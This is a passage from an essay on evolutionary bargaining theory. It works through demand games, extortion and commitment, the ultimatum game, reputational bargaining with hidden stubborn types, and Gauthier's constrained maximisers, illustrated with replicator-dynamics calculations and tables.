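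The calculation assumes that causal agents name 5 to each other. One commenter on the story expected them to size each other up instead, with one naming 6 and the other 4, and thought the resulting noise would destroy the 9-demanders. But if two causal agents sometimes misjudge each other and lose the whole 10, this helps the 9-demanders. When causal agents average v with each other instead of 5, their stable share is 1/(10 − v), which at v = 4 is one sixth instead of one fifth. The 9-demanders would be hurt only if causal agents failed to yield to them.

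### Why the highest demand spreads

Davis's tale has one fixed demand, but the same steps work for any demand d above 5. Let c be the share of causal agents. A causal agent who meets a demander of d names 10 − d, so she earns 5c + (10 − d)(1 − c) on average, and the demander earns dc. These are equal when c = (10 − d)/5, and both types then earn d(10 − d)/5.

| Fixed demand | Causal share | Everyone earns |
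|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 9.9 | 2% | 0.2 |

The population would be better off with demanders of 6 than with demanders of 9, but demanders of 9 would displace them. Suppose demanders of 6 have settled at 20% of the population and a single demander of 9 arrives. She gets 9 from each causal agent and nothing from anyone else, so she earns 7.2 on average while everyone else earns 4.8. Any two demands above 5 add up to more than 10, so agents who make such demands earn only from causal agents, and each earns her demand multiplied by the causal share. Agents with the higher demand therefore earn more whatever the mixture, and their share grows until those with the lower demand have gone. A demander of 6 who enters a mixture of 20% causal agents and 80% demanders of 9 earns 1.2, while everyone else earns 1.8.

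Selection among fixed demands therefore raises the demand and lowers everyone's payoff. If agents can name only whole numbers, the demand stops rising at 9. Against a demand of 10, a causal agent gets nothing whatever she names, so she has no reason to yield.

### An agent who extorts only those who yield

The heroine of Davis's story is a causal agent's descendant called Funk-tunul, whose name is a play on "functional". Tired of yielding, she starts announcing to causal agents that she will name 9. They are outraged, but they take her announcement as fixed and name 1. She still yields to 9-demanders, and when her descendants meet each other they name 5. Her type is a selective extorter:

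| | against 9-demander | against causal | against extorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-demander | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Extorter | 1 | 9 | 5 |

In the 20/80 mixture, the first extorter earns 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 44% more than anyone else. Extorters and causal agents both earn 1 against a 9-demander, but extorters earn 4 more than causal agents against every other opponent, so they replace the causal agents completely.

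This doesn't change what the 9-demanders earn, since they get 9 from either type, or what the yielding agents earn as a group. When an extorter takes 9 from a causal agent and leaves her 1, the two average 5, the same as two causal agents who split evenly. The 9-demanders therefore stay at 80% throughout the replacement, and at the end everyone earns 1.8 again.

If the extorters instead defy the 9-demanders, they also name 9 when they meet one, and both get nothing. A lone defiant extorter in the 20/80 mixture earns 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, the same as everybody else. Davis points out that she might as well be a 9-demander herself. But defiant extorters get 5 from each other, while 9-demanders get nothing from either type. If the extorters' share is f, they earn 5f more than the 9-demanders at every mixture. At a share of 1% the lead is only 0.05, so they spread slowly at first. Once the 9-demanders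 are gone, an extorter earns 4 more than a causal agent. The defiant extorters therefore take over from any starting share above zero, and everyone then earns 5.

In the story, the extorters yield while they are rare and reconsider once they are common. Davis wanted defiance to become the right choice then, and hinted that it might if extorters could arrange to meet each other more often. In a note under the story, Davis withdrew the passage as "bullshit handwaving" because the assumptions did not give the result the plot needed. The algebra does not help, because whatever the population shares, an extorter who defies a 9-demander loses 1 and gains nothing in that meeting.

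A commenter suggested that the extorters might be trying to maximise their share of the population rather than their payoff. In that case, they need to do well relative to the 9-demanders. If extorters make up a share f of the population and 9-demanders a share b, defiance lowers the extorters' average payoff by b and the 9-demanders' by 9f. Replicator dynamics depend on differences in payoff, so defiance is better when 9f is greater than b. With 9-demanders at 80%, extorters should switch to defiance once they pass 8.9% of the population. The commenter used the ratio of the two payoffs instead of the difference, which puts the switch at about 6.9% if the rest of the population is causal. Both results hold even if meetings are random.

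The same commenter suspected that causal agents with this goal would behave the same way, and they would. When a causal agent refuses a 9-demander, her own type loses 1 and the 9-demanders lose 9, and both losses are ordinary effects of her act. She should refuse when 9c exceeds b, which already holds in the 20/80 mixture. A functional agent who cares only about her own payoff should yield, as she would to a locked steering wheel. The goal therefore makes an agent defiant here, whichever of the two theories she follows. Another commenter made a similar point about the extortion itself, which succeeds because Funk-tunul announces her number first. Any causal agent who could do that credibly would do it too, and the population would be in a commitment race.

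Davis's idea that like should meet like does help, because 9-demanders then meet each other more often, but it doesn't make defiance more attractive. Suppose each agent meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. Defiance then lowers the extorters' payoff by (1 − r)b and the 9-demanders' payoff by 9(1 − r)f, so extorters should defy at the same point as before. But 9-demanders do worse even if every other type yields to them. If causal agents are the only other type, the causal share becomes (1 + 4r)/(5(1 − r)), which rises from 20% at r = 0 to 45% at r = 0.2. The 9-demanders disappear once r reaches four ninths.

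In *Models and Reality* (1999), Barrett, Eells and colleagues review the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which uses this kind of sorting to explain why people divide things equally. They accept that sorting lets equal division win from more starting points, but observe that people often choose whom they deal with, and that a greedy bargainer will look for modest partners and avoid other greedy ones. They suspect this favours mixtures of greedy and modest agents over equal division. In Davis's population, a 9-demander would seek out causal agents, while causal agents would try to deal only with each other, so whether sorting helps depends on which of them gets to choose.

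### Agents who always name five

Another commenter on the story thought the causal agents could easily solve their problem by committing to name 5. In any mixture of agents who always name 9 and agents who always name 5, only those who name 5 ever receive anything, and only when they meet each other, so they take over from any starting share.

That is correct for those two types. The result changes if causal agents are also present:

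| | against 9-demander | against causal | against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-demander | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fair | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A fair agent here names 5 to everybody, including 9-demanders. When there are no 9-demanders, fair and causal agents all earn 5 and their shares of the population drift. A newly arrived 9-demander gets 9 from causal agents and nothing from fair ones, so she earns 9c on average, where c is the causal agents' share of the population. That exceeds 5 only if c is more than five ninths, about 56%. Below that, the 9-demanders die out.

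Suppose the causal share has drifted up to 70%. The first 9-demander earns 6.3, so her type spreads. A causal agent gets 1 from each meeting with a 9-demander and a fair agent gets nothing, so fair agents lose share to causal ones as long as any 9-demanders remain. This gives the 9-demanders more agents who yield. The fair agents vanish, and the population ends up 20% causal agents and 80% 9-demanders.

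Fair agents can return to the 20/80 mixture only in a large group. A lone fair agent gets 5 from the one fifth who are causal and nothing from the others, so she earns 1 on average, while everyone else earns 1.8. If c is the causal share and ρ is the number of fair agents for each causal agent, the replicator equations for the three types keep (1/c − 5)/ρ − 5 ln ρ constant. It follows that fair agents who join all at once must make up at least 30% of the resulting population to drive out the 9-demanders. A smaller group reduces the 9-demanders' share for a while and then disappears. A group only just large enough leaves the causal share slightly below 56%, and a little drift can then let the 9-demanders back in.

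When a fair agent refuses a demand for 9, it loses 1 and the demander loses 9. These refusals keep 9-demanders out of the population, which protects fair and causal agents equally, but only the fair agents lose payoff by refusing. Defenders in Chicken had the same problem.

How long the protection lasts depends partly on chance. Neutral drift is as likely to raise a share as to lower it, so the share's expected value stays where it started. If causal agents start at 10%, their chance of reaching five ninths before dying out is so 0.1 divided by 5/9, or 18%. If they start at 30%, it is 54%. If they die out, the population is safe only until new causal agents appear.

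The defiant extorters have the same weakness. Once they have taken over, no 9-demanders remain, so an extorter who would yield to one earns the same as an extorter who would not. If the share of yielding extorters drifts above five ninths, 9-demanders can invade again.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent can make a demand of 9 unprofitable without always refusing it. Suppose she names 1 against a 9-demander with probability q and 5 otherwise. The 9-demander then expects 9q. If q is below 5/9, this is less than the 5 that a fair division would give. Against a demand of d, the limit is 5/d, so she can accept a demand of 6 up to 83% of the time and a demand of 8 up to 62% of the time. Yudkowsky and others recommend this rule as a defence against commitment races.

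Refusing at random loses less than always refusing, but it also deters 9-demanders less, so fewer causal agents can be protected by the refusers. If a share c of the population are causal agents and the rest are random refusers who accept with probability q, a 9-demander earns 9(c + q(1 − c)). She can invade when c is greater than (5 − 9q)/(9(1 − q)).

| Chance of accepting 1 | Loss to refuser per 9-demander met, compared with causal agent | Causal share above which 9-demanders invade |
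|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 56% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 55% | 0.45 | 1% |

A refuser who accepts 55% of the time wastes as little as the rule allows, but the rule then works only if almost everyone follows it. DiGiovanni's objection therefore applies, but selection weakens it, because 9-demanders, who never adapt, have fewer descendants if they meet enough refusers. If the refusers never accept, a little under half the population is enough.

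Accepting slightly more often than the limit does little damage. If everyone else accepts 60% of the time, the 9-demanders reach a stable share of 40% and everyone earns 3.24, still well above 1.8. But random refusal is still hard to get started, because in the 20/80 mixture a refuser who accepts with probability q earns 1 + 0.8q, which is below 1.8 unless she always accepts.

### Evolution in the ultimatum game

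A 9-demander who meets a causal agent is in effect issuing an ultimatum. Economists have studied this situation since the 1980s as the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should make the smallest one. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium because every player chooses a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

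Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, traces the proposer's advantage to commitment, since the proposer has only one move and cannot revise her demand. If the responder could bind himself in advance to a minimum share and make this known, he would in effect be the one issuing the ultimatum. Skyrms illustrates this with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically so that its builders cannot change their minds, but is useless because they have kept it secret.

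Real people do not behave as the equilibrium predicts. According to the summary of experiments in *“Anything Goes” in an Ultimatum Game?* (Vanderschraaf, 2025), the most common offers in most of the societies studied are 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. The question for a population model is how a willingness to refuse could survive selection when each refusal costs the responder money.

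Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulate a population of proposers and a population of responders who divide 40 units. A proposer's type is the amount she offers, from 1 to 40, and a responder's type is the smallest offer he accepts. Each type starts with an equal share of its population. Under replicator dynamics, proposers end up offering 9 units, a little over 20% of the total, although the subgame-perfect offer is 1.

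Once almost all proposers offer 9, responders who refuse anything less can survive because they earn the same as responders who would accept 1, so selection hardly favours either. The fair agents' shares drifted for the same reason when there were no 9-demanders.

To see whether this outcome is robust, Gale and colleagues add noise. In each population, a small fraction of agents misread the situation and pick up behaviour at random, so a few proposers are always making low offers. The most common offer then depends on which population is noisier:

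| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

Noise among proposers produces low offers, and responders who refuse them earn less than those who accept, while noise among responders keeps producing new refusers. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because agents take less care when less is at stake and a responder who faces a tiny offer has little to lose. When they model this by letting each population's noise fall as its stakes rise, the offer is 9 in all sixteen settings they try.

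They warn readers not to attach much importance to the 20% figure, which changes with the kind of noise. Offers also depend on the starting point. In a version where all responders begin with the same minimum, a minimum of 3 leads to offers of 3 and a minimum of 9 to offers of 9. Higher starting minimums usually lead to offers of 10.

A smaller game shows the mechanism exactly. A proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one, which gives her 3 and the responder 1 if he accepts. If a fraction y of responders accept low offers, a low offer earns 3y on average, which beats the high offer's 2 only when y is more than two thirds. The corresponding threshold in the demand game was five ninths. Noise pushes responders towards an even split between accepting and refusing, where low offers do worse than high ones, while selection pushes them towards accepting. Gale and colleagues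 prove that high offers can last only if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. Low offers are then rare, and between 41% and 50% of responders would refuse one.

Refusal is harder to sustain with Davis's numbers, where the high offer gives both players 5 and the low one gives the proposer 9 and the responder 1. By the same calculation, responders must then be 9 + 4√5, or about 18, times as noisy as proposers. Refusal by half the responders only narrowly deters demands of 9, since a low offer then earns the proposer 4.5 on average and a high offer earns 5.

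Later work has found two weaknesses in this explanation. The first is that it depends on which responses the model allows. Gale and colleagues let responders choose only a minimum, so anyone who accepts an offer also accepts all better ones. Vanderschraaf simulates a game in which players divide six pieces and proposers offer from one to five. He lets responders accept any combination of offers, which gives 32 responder types. Of 10,000 runs from random starting population shares, 6,298 end with proposers offering one piece and 2,756 with them offering two. When he restricts responders to minimums, or to accepting offers within some range, most runs end with offers well above the lowest.

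The starting populations explain much of the difference. If all 32 types are equally common, half the responders accept any given offer, so a proposer does best by offering one piece, which earns 2.5 on average. If the five minimums are equally common, only a fifth of responders accept one piece and three fifths accept three. Offering one piece earns 1 on average, while offering three earns 1.8. Responders who differ only in their minimums therefore push proposers towards higher offers from the start. Vanderschraaf thinks real people probably consider only a few simple responses, but he sees no reason in rational choice theory to single out minimums.

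Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the noise produces most of the generosity. Agents who pick a minimum at random from the whole range ask, on average, for about half the money. Selection keeps most responders' minimums far below that, so these random newcomers raise the average regardless of what refusing costs. When they allow only small changes from an agent's previous behaviour, which removes most of this bias, they need much higher mutation rates to reach the same offers.

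Akdeniz and van Veelen also compare the models with what responders in laboratories say they would accept. If refusal survives only because noise keeps reintroducing it, the most common minimum should be zero, and each higher minimum should be rarer. The experiments don't show this pattern. They conclude that any successful model must give refusers some benefit, and they find one in a 2000 model by Nowak and colleagues, in which proposers can sometimes learn how little a responder will accept. Responders who accept low offers then receive low offers, while a reputation for refusing them brings higher ones, so evolution can produce Skyrms's precommitted responder.

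Fair agents in the demand game get this benefit from selective extorters, who can tell whom they are facing and have no reason to demand 9 from an agent who will name 5 regardless. They don't get it from 9-demanders, who name 9 to everybody. Suppose a population contains causal agents, fair agents and extorters, but no 9-demanders, and let c and f be the shares of causal agents and extorters. An extorter takes 9 from each causal agent and splits evenly with everyone else, so it earns 5 + 4c. A fair agent earns 5, and a causal agent earns 5 − 4f. The average is exactly 5, so the fair agents' share stays constant while extorters replace causal agents one for one. Causal agents disappear because they don't refuse extorters, which would earn them 4 more in each such meeting. But extorters still yield to fixed demands, so if they end up with more than five ninths of the population, 9-demanders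 can invade.

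## Stubborn bargainers who look like everyone else

An agent who always names 9 gets 9 from a causal agent only if the causal agent recognises her. Suppose that all bargainers look alike, that a few will never accept less than a fixed amount, and that the rest can haggle for as long as they like. Anyone can then pretend to be one of the few, and the longer she holds out, the more reason the other side has to think that she cannot give in. This differs from Chicken, where each driver acts once and a hidden lock gained a driver nothing over her neighbours.

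Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) presents the standard model of this situation. Its stubborn players are committed agents whose type is hidden, and its "rational" players are causal agents. Roger Myerson's earlier model, described in Fanning and Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), allowed only one of the two players to be stubborn.

### Waiting for the other to give in

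Two players divide 10. Each is stubborn with probability 5%, and a stubborn player demands 6 and never takes less. Rational players also demand 6, because any other demand would reveal that they are rational. The demands add up to 12, so neither player gets anything until one accepts 4. Both discount future payoffs at 10% a month.

A rational player who accepts now gets 4, so she loses 0.4 in interest for each month she waits. If the other player gives in first, she gets 6, a gain of 2. Waiting is exactly as good as accepting if he gives in at a rate of 0.4/2, or 20% a month. At a higher rate she would wait, and at a lower rate she would accept at once, so in equilibrium each player gives in at a rate of 20% a month. In general, a player who demands b against an opponent who demands a and discounts at rate r must give in at the rate r(10 − b)/(a + b − 10).

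Stubborn players never give in, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. The probability starts at 5%, passes 13% after five months and 36% after ten, and reaches 100% just before the end of the fifteenth. By then every rational player has given in, so if both players are still holding out, both are stubborn and they never agree. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that this is rare. Here it happens in one meeting in 400.

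Rational players gain nothing by pretending to be stubborn. Each is indifferent between giving in now and giving in later, so each expects 4, which she could have had by giving in at the start. Two rational players who trusted each other would have taken 5 each. Delay therefore destroys about a fifth of the total, even though only one player in twenty is stubborn, and it would destroy as much if only one in a million were. More patient players would lose the same amount, because players who discounted half as fast would wait twice as long.

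### Why a smaller demand is stronger

Suppose that one player demands 7 and the other 6. By the same calculation, the player demanding 6 gives in at 13.3% a month and the player demanding 7 at 10%. The reputation of the player demanding 6 therefore grows faster, and would reach certainty after 22 months, against 30 for the other. But the two reputations must reach certainty together, because a rational player who was sure of facing a stubborn one would give in immediately. The player demanding 7 makes up the difference by giving in at the start with probability 53%. If she doesn't, her opponent takes this as evidence that she is stubborn, so her reputation starts from a higher level.

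The player demanding 6 then expects 4.6 and the player demanding 7 expects 4. The advantage grows as stubborn players become rarer, because the race lasts longer and the faster growth has a larger effect. The player demanding 7 gives in at once 82% of the time if one player in a thousand is stubborn, and 97% of the time if one in a million is.

Rational players therefore have a reason to imitate moderate stubborn types, if there are any. Abreu and Gul show that if stubborn players of many kinds exist and all are very rare, each rational player gets a share inversely proportional to her discount rate. Two equally patient players get 5 each, while a player who discounts at 5% gets 6.67 against one who discounts at 10%. They also find that delay disappears as stubborn players become rare. Ariel Rubinstein had derived the same results in 1982 for players who take turns making offers and have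 no doubts about each other.

The outcome does not depend on who makes offers and when, as long as both players can make them often. A player who drops her demand from 6 to 5.5 halfway through reveals that she is rational, while her opponent might still be stubborn. If he keeps refusing, she will eventually become convinced that he is stubborn, so there is some date by which she gives in. Shortly before that date, waiting makes sense for her only if he is very likely to give in within the next few moments, and he has no reason to do so when he has nearly won. She should therefore give in earlier, and the same argument applies to the earlier date. When offers are frequent, the date moves back to the present, so a player who lowers her demand might as well concede.

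### What rationality costs

Abreu and Gul assume that some players are stubborn. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, ask whether selection would keep such players in the population.

When types are hidden, a stubborn player can't earn more than a rational one, because a rational player can do everything a stubborn player does, including holding out forever. In the example where everyone demands 6, the two types do equally well except against stubborn opponents. A rational player eventually accepts 4 from a stubborn opponent, which is worth 0.9 after fifteen months of discounting, while a stubborn player gets nothing. These meetings are 5% of the total, so stubborn players average 3.96 and rational players 4. The gap falls to 0.004 if only 1% are stubborn, so selection removes stubborn players more and more slowly as they become rarer.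 Visible commitment did better in the earlier models because causal drivers couldn't fake a locked wheel.

Abreu and Sethi add the assumption that rational players lose some payoff, however small, for their greater sophistication. Suppose the loss is 0.1 when two players divide 10. In a population of equally patient rational players, any two agree on 5 each and keep 4.9. A newcomer who always demands 5 reaches the same agreement but keeps all 5, so her type spreads. A population without stubborn players is therefore never evolutionarily stable, because a player with a fixed demand can imitate the usual agreement without that loss.

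If everyone always demands 5, nobody can invade. A player who never takes less than 6 gets nothing, one who asks for 4 gets less than 5, and a rational one loses some of her payoff to thinking she doesn't need. In the demand game, the causal share could drift upwards among fair agents until 9-demanders could invade, but selection removes the causal agents if thinking lowers their payoff at all.

### Sixes and fours

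The population can also settle into much worse equilibria. We can find them by assuming that rational players adjust their bargaining to the current mixture of types before the types' shares change, and that the shares then change until all surviving types earn the same. Friedman and Singh (2006) developed this two-speed equilibrium concept for another game in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, and note that Abreu and Sethi had independently used essentially the same one.

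In a mix of rational players and stubborn 6-demanders, with the cost still at 0.1, rational players now earn 3.9. If a fraction s of the players are stubborn, a stubborn player earns 4 − 4s^1.5, which is also 3.9 when s is about 8.5%. But a player who demands 4 and never takes less can invade this mixture. She agrees at once with everybody who demands 6 and gets 4 with no thinking cost.

Suppose 4-demanders make up a share y of the population. When two of them meet, 2 is left over, and a coin toss decides whose proposal stands, so they average 5 each. (In the demand game of the previous section, the 2 would have been lost.) The 4-demanders earn 5y + 4(1 − y), or 4 + y. Rational players still demand 6, and the 4-demanders accept, so the rational players earn 6y + 4(1 − y) − 0.1, or 3.9 + 2y. The two payoffs are equal at y = 10%. The stubborn 6-demanders earn the same as the others when they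 make up 9.2% of those who demand 6, which is 8.3% of the population. The remaining 81.7% are rational, and everyone earns 4.1. The population returns to this mixture after a small disturbance.

Each player earns 0.9 less than an even split would give. Nearly 0.8 of the loss comes from waiting, mostly by rational players who are pretending to each other that they are stubborn. Clashes between two stubborn players account for little of it, since they are fewer than 1% of meetings.

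Other stubborn types fail to enter this mixture. A player who never takes less than 7 gets nothing from the 4-demanders, who won't go down to 3, and this is enough to bring her below 3.6. Rational players imitate a stubborn 5-demander just enough that demanding 5 pays them no more than demanding 6, so her only possible advantage is the saved cost. Her disputes with 6-demanders last under six months at most, instead of twelve, so she gives up more by refusing 4 from a stubborn 6-demander than she would after a longer dispute. She earns 4.02 and her type dies out.

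Abreu and Gul's result that delay disappears doesn't apply here, because it requires moderate stubborn players who are not much rarer than the greedy ones, and selection keeps removing the moderate ones.

The same calculation works for other pairs of demands that add up to 10. With the cost at 0.1, the stable mixtures are:

| Stubborn demands | Low demanders | Stubborn high demanders | Rational | Everyone earns |
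|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 5.2 | 50% | 3% | 47% | 4.9 |
| 4 and 6 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 4.1 |
| 3 and 7 | 5% | 23% | 72% | 3.1 |
| 2 and 8 | 3% | 46% | 51% | 2.1 |
| 1 and 9 | 3% | 76% | 22% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 and 9.8 | 2% | 97% | 1% | 0.3 |

The working-paper version, Abreu and Sethi (2001), reports this range for the model in general, from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus. It also finds that the long-run share of stubborn players is greatest when the loss is either negligible or almost complete. The table shows the same pattern. Together, the two kinds of stubborn player make up 53% of the population in the first row, 18% in the second and 99% in the last.

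Rational players have the advantage that they can demand a lot and still give in when necessary. This is hardly worth 0.1 when the demands are 4.8 and 5.2, because demanding more gains little, or when they are 0.2 and 9.8, because giving in brings only 0.2. Between these extremes, giving in is worth something and rational players are common.

Lowering the cost of rationality from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the stubborn share from 18% to 3% in the mixture of 4 and 6, but only from 78% to 60% in the mixture of 1 and 9. A cost of one thousandth of the prize is enough to keep most of the latter population stubborn.

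The effect also occurs outside bargaining. Some earlier models found that rational agents who care about others' payoffs can be evolutionarily stable when they compete only with other rational agents. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds agents who simply commit to an act, and the caring agents are then no longer the only stable ones.

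### Stubborn players who choose their demands

All this assumes that a stubborn player's demand is part of her type. In Shinichi Kambe's 1999 model, everyone is instead rational when naming a demand and then, with some probability, becomes unable to retreat from it. A demand therefore gives no information about who is stubborn, and a player who demands too much loses the race described above. Two equal players each ask for 5 and agree immediately, even if the chance of becoming stubborn is large. Abreu and Gul's model predicts delay in that case.

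In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022), players know from the start whether they are stubborn, and stubborn players choose their opening demand but can't back down from it. When stubborn players are rare, rational players can end up with any feasible payoff, after a delay of any length.

The difference comes from how opponents interpret each demand. In Abreu and Gul's model, the stubborn players' demands are fixed, so the chance that someone who asks for 6 is stubborn depends only on how many rational players imitate them. In Sanktjohanser's model, it also depends on what stubborn players choose to demand. Asking for 5 is a bad idea, even for a stubborn player, if everyone believes that a player who asks for 5 is rational, while asking for 9 can be worthwhile if everyone believes that a player who asks for 9 is probably stubborn. Many such sets of beliefs are self-sustaining.

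Sanktjohanser thinks the right assumption depends on the case. An employee whose manager has sent her to state a price she can't change is like one of Abreu and Gul's stubborn players. A political leader who privately knows that voters would punish a retreat is different, because the leader chooses a demand with that in mind.

In a revision of the paper, Sanktjohanser (2025) adds that common stubborn players lead to either immediate agreement or long delays. Abreu and Sethi found the largest shares of stubborn players at the same two extremes, though selection determines the shares in their model, while Sanktjohanser takes them as given.

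Stubborn players of Sanktjohanser's kind would probably not survive in Abreu and Sethi's population. They work out which demand will be most convincing, and that sort of thinking lowers a rational player's payoff by 0.1. If it lowers theirs by the same amount, they have no advantage to make up for being unable to give in, because a rational player can make the same demand and hold out for as long as they do. Abreu and Sethi's stubborn players survive because they follow a fixed rule, which lowers their payoff less than thinking would.

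Hidden commitment can also survive without a penalty for thinking if others can partly detect it. In Friedman and Singh's game, one player can trust another, who can then cooperate or betray her. Vengeful players punish betrayal even though this lowers their own payoff. This deters betrayal only if the second player can tell which type he faces, and he sees a noisy signal of her type. The game has two long-run equilibria. In one, only players without a taste for revenge survive, and there are no gains from trust. In the other, both types survive and gain from trust. Friedman and Singh note that the second player can't rely only on what he infers from her move. He must perceive something of her type directly, as the drivers in Chicken did when they noticed a fraction of the locked wheels.

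### Imitation in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in a series of laboratory experiments. They introduced obstinate types for subjects to imitate, then compared the subjects' demands and the length of their disputes with the theory's predictions.

The subjects imitated the obstinate types, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often than predicted and their disputes lasted longer. In the model, a player expects exactly 4 from waiting because her opponent gives in at the equilibrium rate. If opponents give in more slowly, waiting earns less than 4, and a player who settles for 4 at once does better than one who pretends to be obstinate.

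Some subjects did settle in this way. Embrey and colleagues found evidence of "complementary types", whose opening demands leave exactly what the obstinate types want, like the 4-demanders who spread among players demanding 6. The researchers conclude that the model is most useful where the source of obstinate behaviour is well established.

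## Gauthier's constrained maximisers and cycles of cooperation

Friedman and Singh's vengeful players survived because others could partly perceive their type. The philosopher David Gauthier had already based a defence of morality on the same possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximiser" always plays the best reply, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is a causal agent. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it believes share its disposition and defects against everyone else.

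According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because that disposition gives the highest utility practically attainable in dealings with similar people, and that it is then rational to act on the disposition. Philosophers have mostly disputed the step from acquiring the disposition to acting on it. A population model doesn't need that step, because selection depends only on payoffs.

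Gauthier also considered an argument for being a straightforward maximiser. If other people's behaviour did not depend on your disposition, you would always do at least as well by being one, because a straightforward maximiser takes whatever gains the others leave open. He replied that people who can tell your disposition will not give a straightforward maximiser the same opportunities as a constrained one.

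### When the disposition pays

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1, mutual cooperation gives u'' each, mutual defection gives u' each, and the exploited player gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that one of them mistakes a causal agent for her own kind and cooperates while he defects. In all other meetings both players defect. The average payoffs are then

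constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

causal: u' + rq(1 − u').

Both types start from u', the payoff of a world without cooperation. The constrained type gains from her own kind and loses to causal agents, who gain from her mistakes. She earns more than they do when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The payoffs 10, 7, 4 and 1 from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma scale to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which are evenly spaced like those in Gauthier's illustration. With these payoffs, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, p/q is 4, so r must be greater than 1/3.

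This is a threshold case. On the original scale, the constrained type's lead over the causal type is 1.8r − 0.6, and the replicator equation is

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(1.8r − 0.6).

Above one third, constrained maximisers take over and each earns 6.4. Below it, causal agents take over and each earns 4. With p fixed at 0.8, the threshold moves quickly as q changes:

| Chance of a costly mistake (q) | Share above which constrained maximisers take over |
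|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 or more | none |

Gauthier's condition specifies when constrained maximisation is advantageous, but not how enough people come to have the disposition. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues describe the usual answers, which are that several cooperators arise at once and cross the invasion barrier together, or that they arise in clusters. Clustering helps a great deal here. If rare constrained maximisers meet each other in a fraction s of their meetings, their average payoff is 3.4 + 3s, compared with 4 for causal agents, so they can invade once s exceeds one fifth.

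A single newcomer can also spread past the threshold by chance. Nowak and colleagues found that in a large population where payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied, a lone newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral one if its threshold is below one third. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the threshold is one third, so a lone constrained maximiser is as likely to take over as a neutral newcomer. If q is 0.1, she is more likely to.

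### Reading dispositions, and faking them

The economist Ken Binmore calls reasoning of this kind the fallacy of the transparent disposition. He doubts its assumptions that people can bind themselves in advance to a way of playing and that others can then see that they have done so.

Gauthier's condition partly answers the objection, because it requires only that p be more than twice q, not that agents be transparent. In a population of constrained maximisers who each earn 6.4, a causal newcomer earns 4 + 6q, so he does worse than they do unless they mistake him for one of them at least 40% of the time. If agents cannot tell each other's types apart, p equals q, and no starting share of constrained maximisers lets them outperform causal agents.

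The harder part of the objection is that selection also acts on the signals. A causal agent who passes more often for a cooperator gets higher payoffs than other causal agents, so causal agents should become better at passing. Gauthier thought that constrained maximisers would have good reason to improve their ability to detect the dispositions of others. They do while causal agents remain, but once those have gone, the ability brings no benefit, and selection acts against it if it reduces payoffs at all.

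### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

A constrained maximiser who cooperates with anyone willing to cooperate passes up a gain when she meets an unconditional cooperator, who would cooperate with her regardless. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, sides with Gauthier about moral constraint, and builds programs that compete in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. One of his designs, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators. If all types recognise each other, the payoffs to the row type are:

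| | against causal | against unconditional | against conditional | against reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Reciprocal cooperators earn 3 more than conditional ones for every unconditional cooperator they meet, so Gauthier's conditional cooperation is not the most profitable disposition available. The functional agent in the first section had the same payoffs as the reciprocal cooperator.

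A defender of Gauthier can reply that reciprocal cooperators soon lose their advantage. Unconditional cooperators earn only 1 from them and soon die out, after which conditional and reciprocal cooperators earn the same. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, ran further simulations of the two games with both types, using the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent contracts. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, later took up a conjecture by Sethi and Somanathan, who had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference survive selection but suspected that fewer would survive in competition with one another.

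### The price of checking

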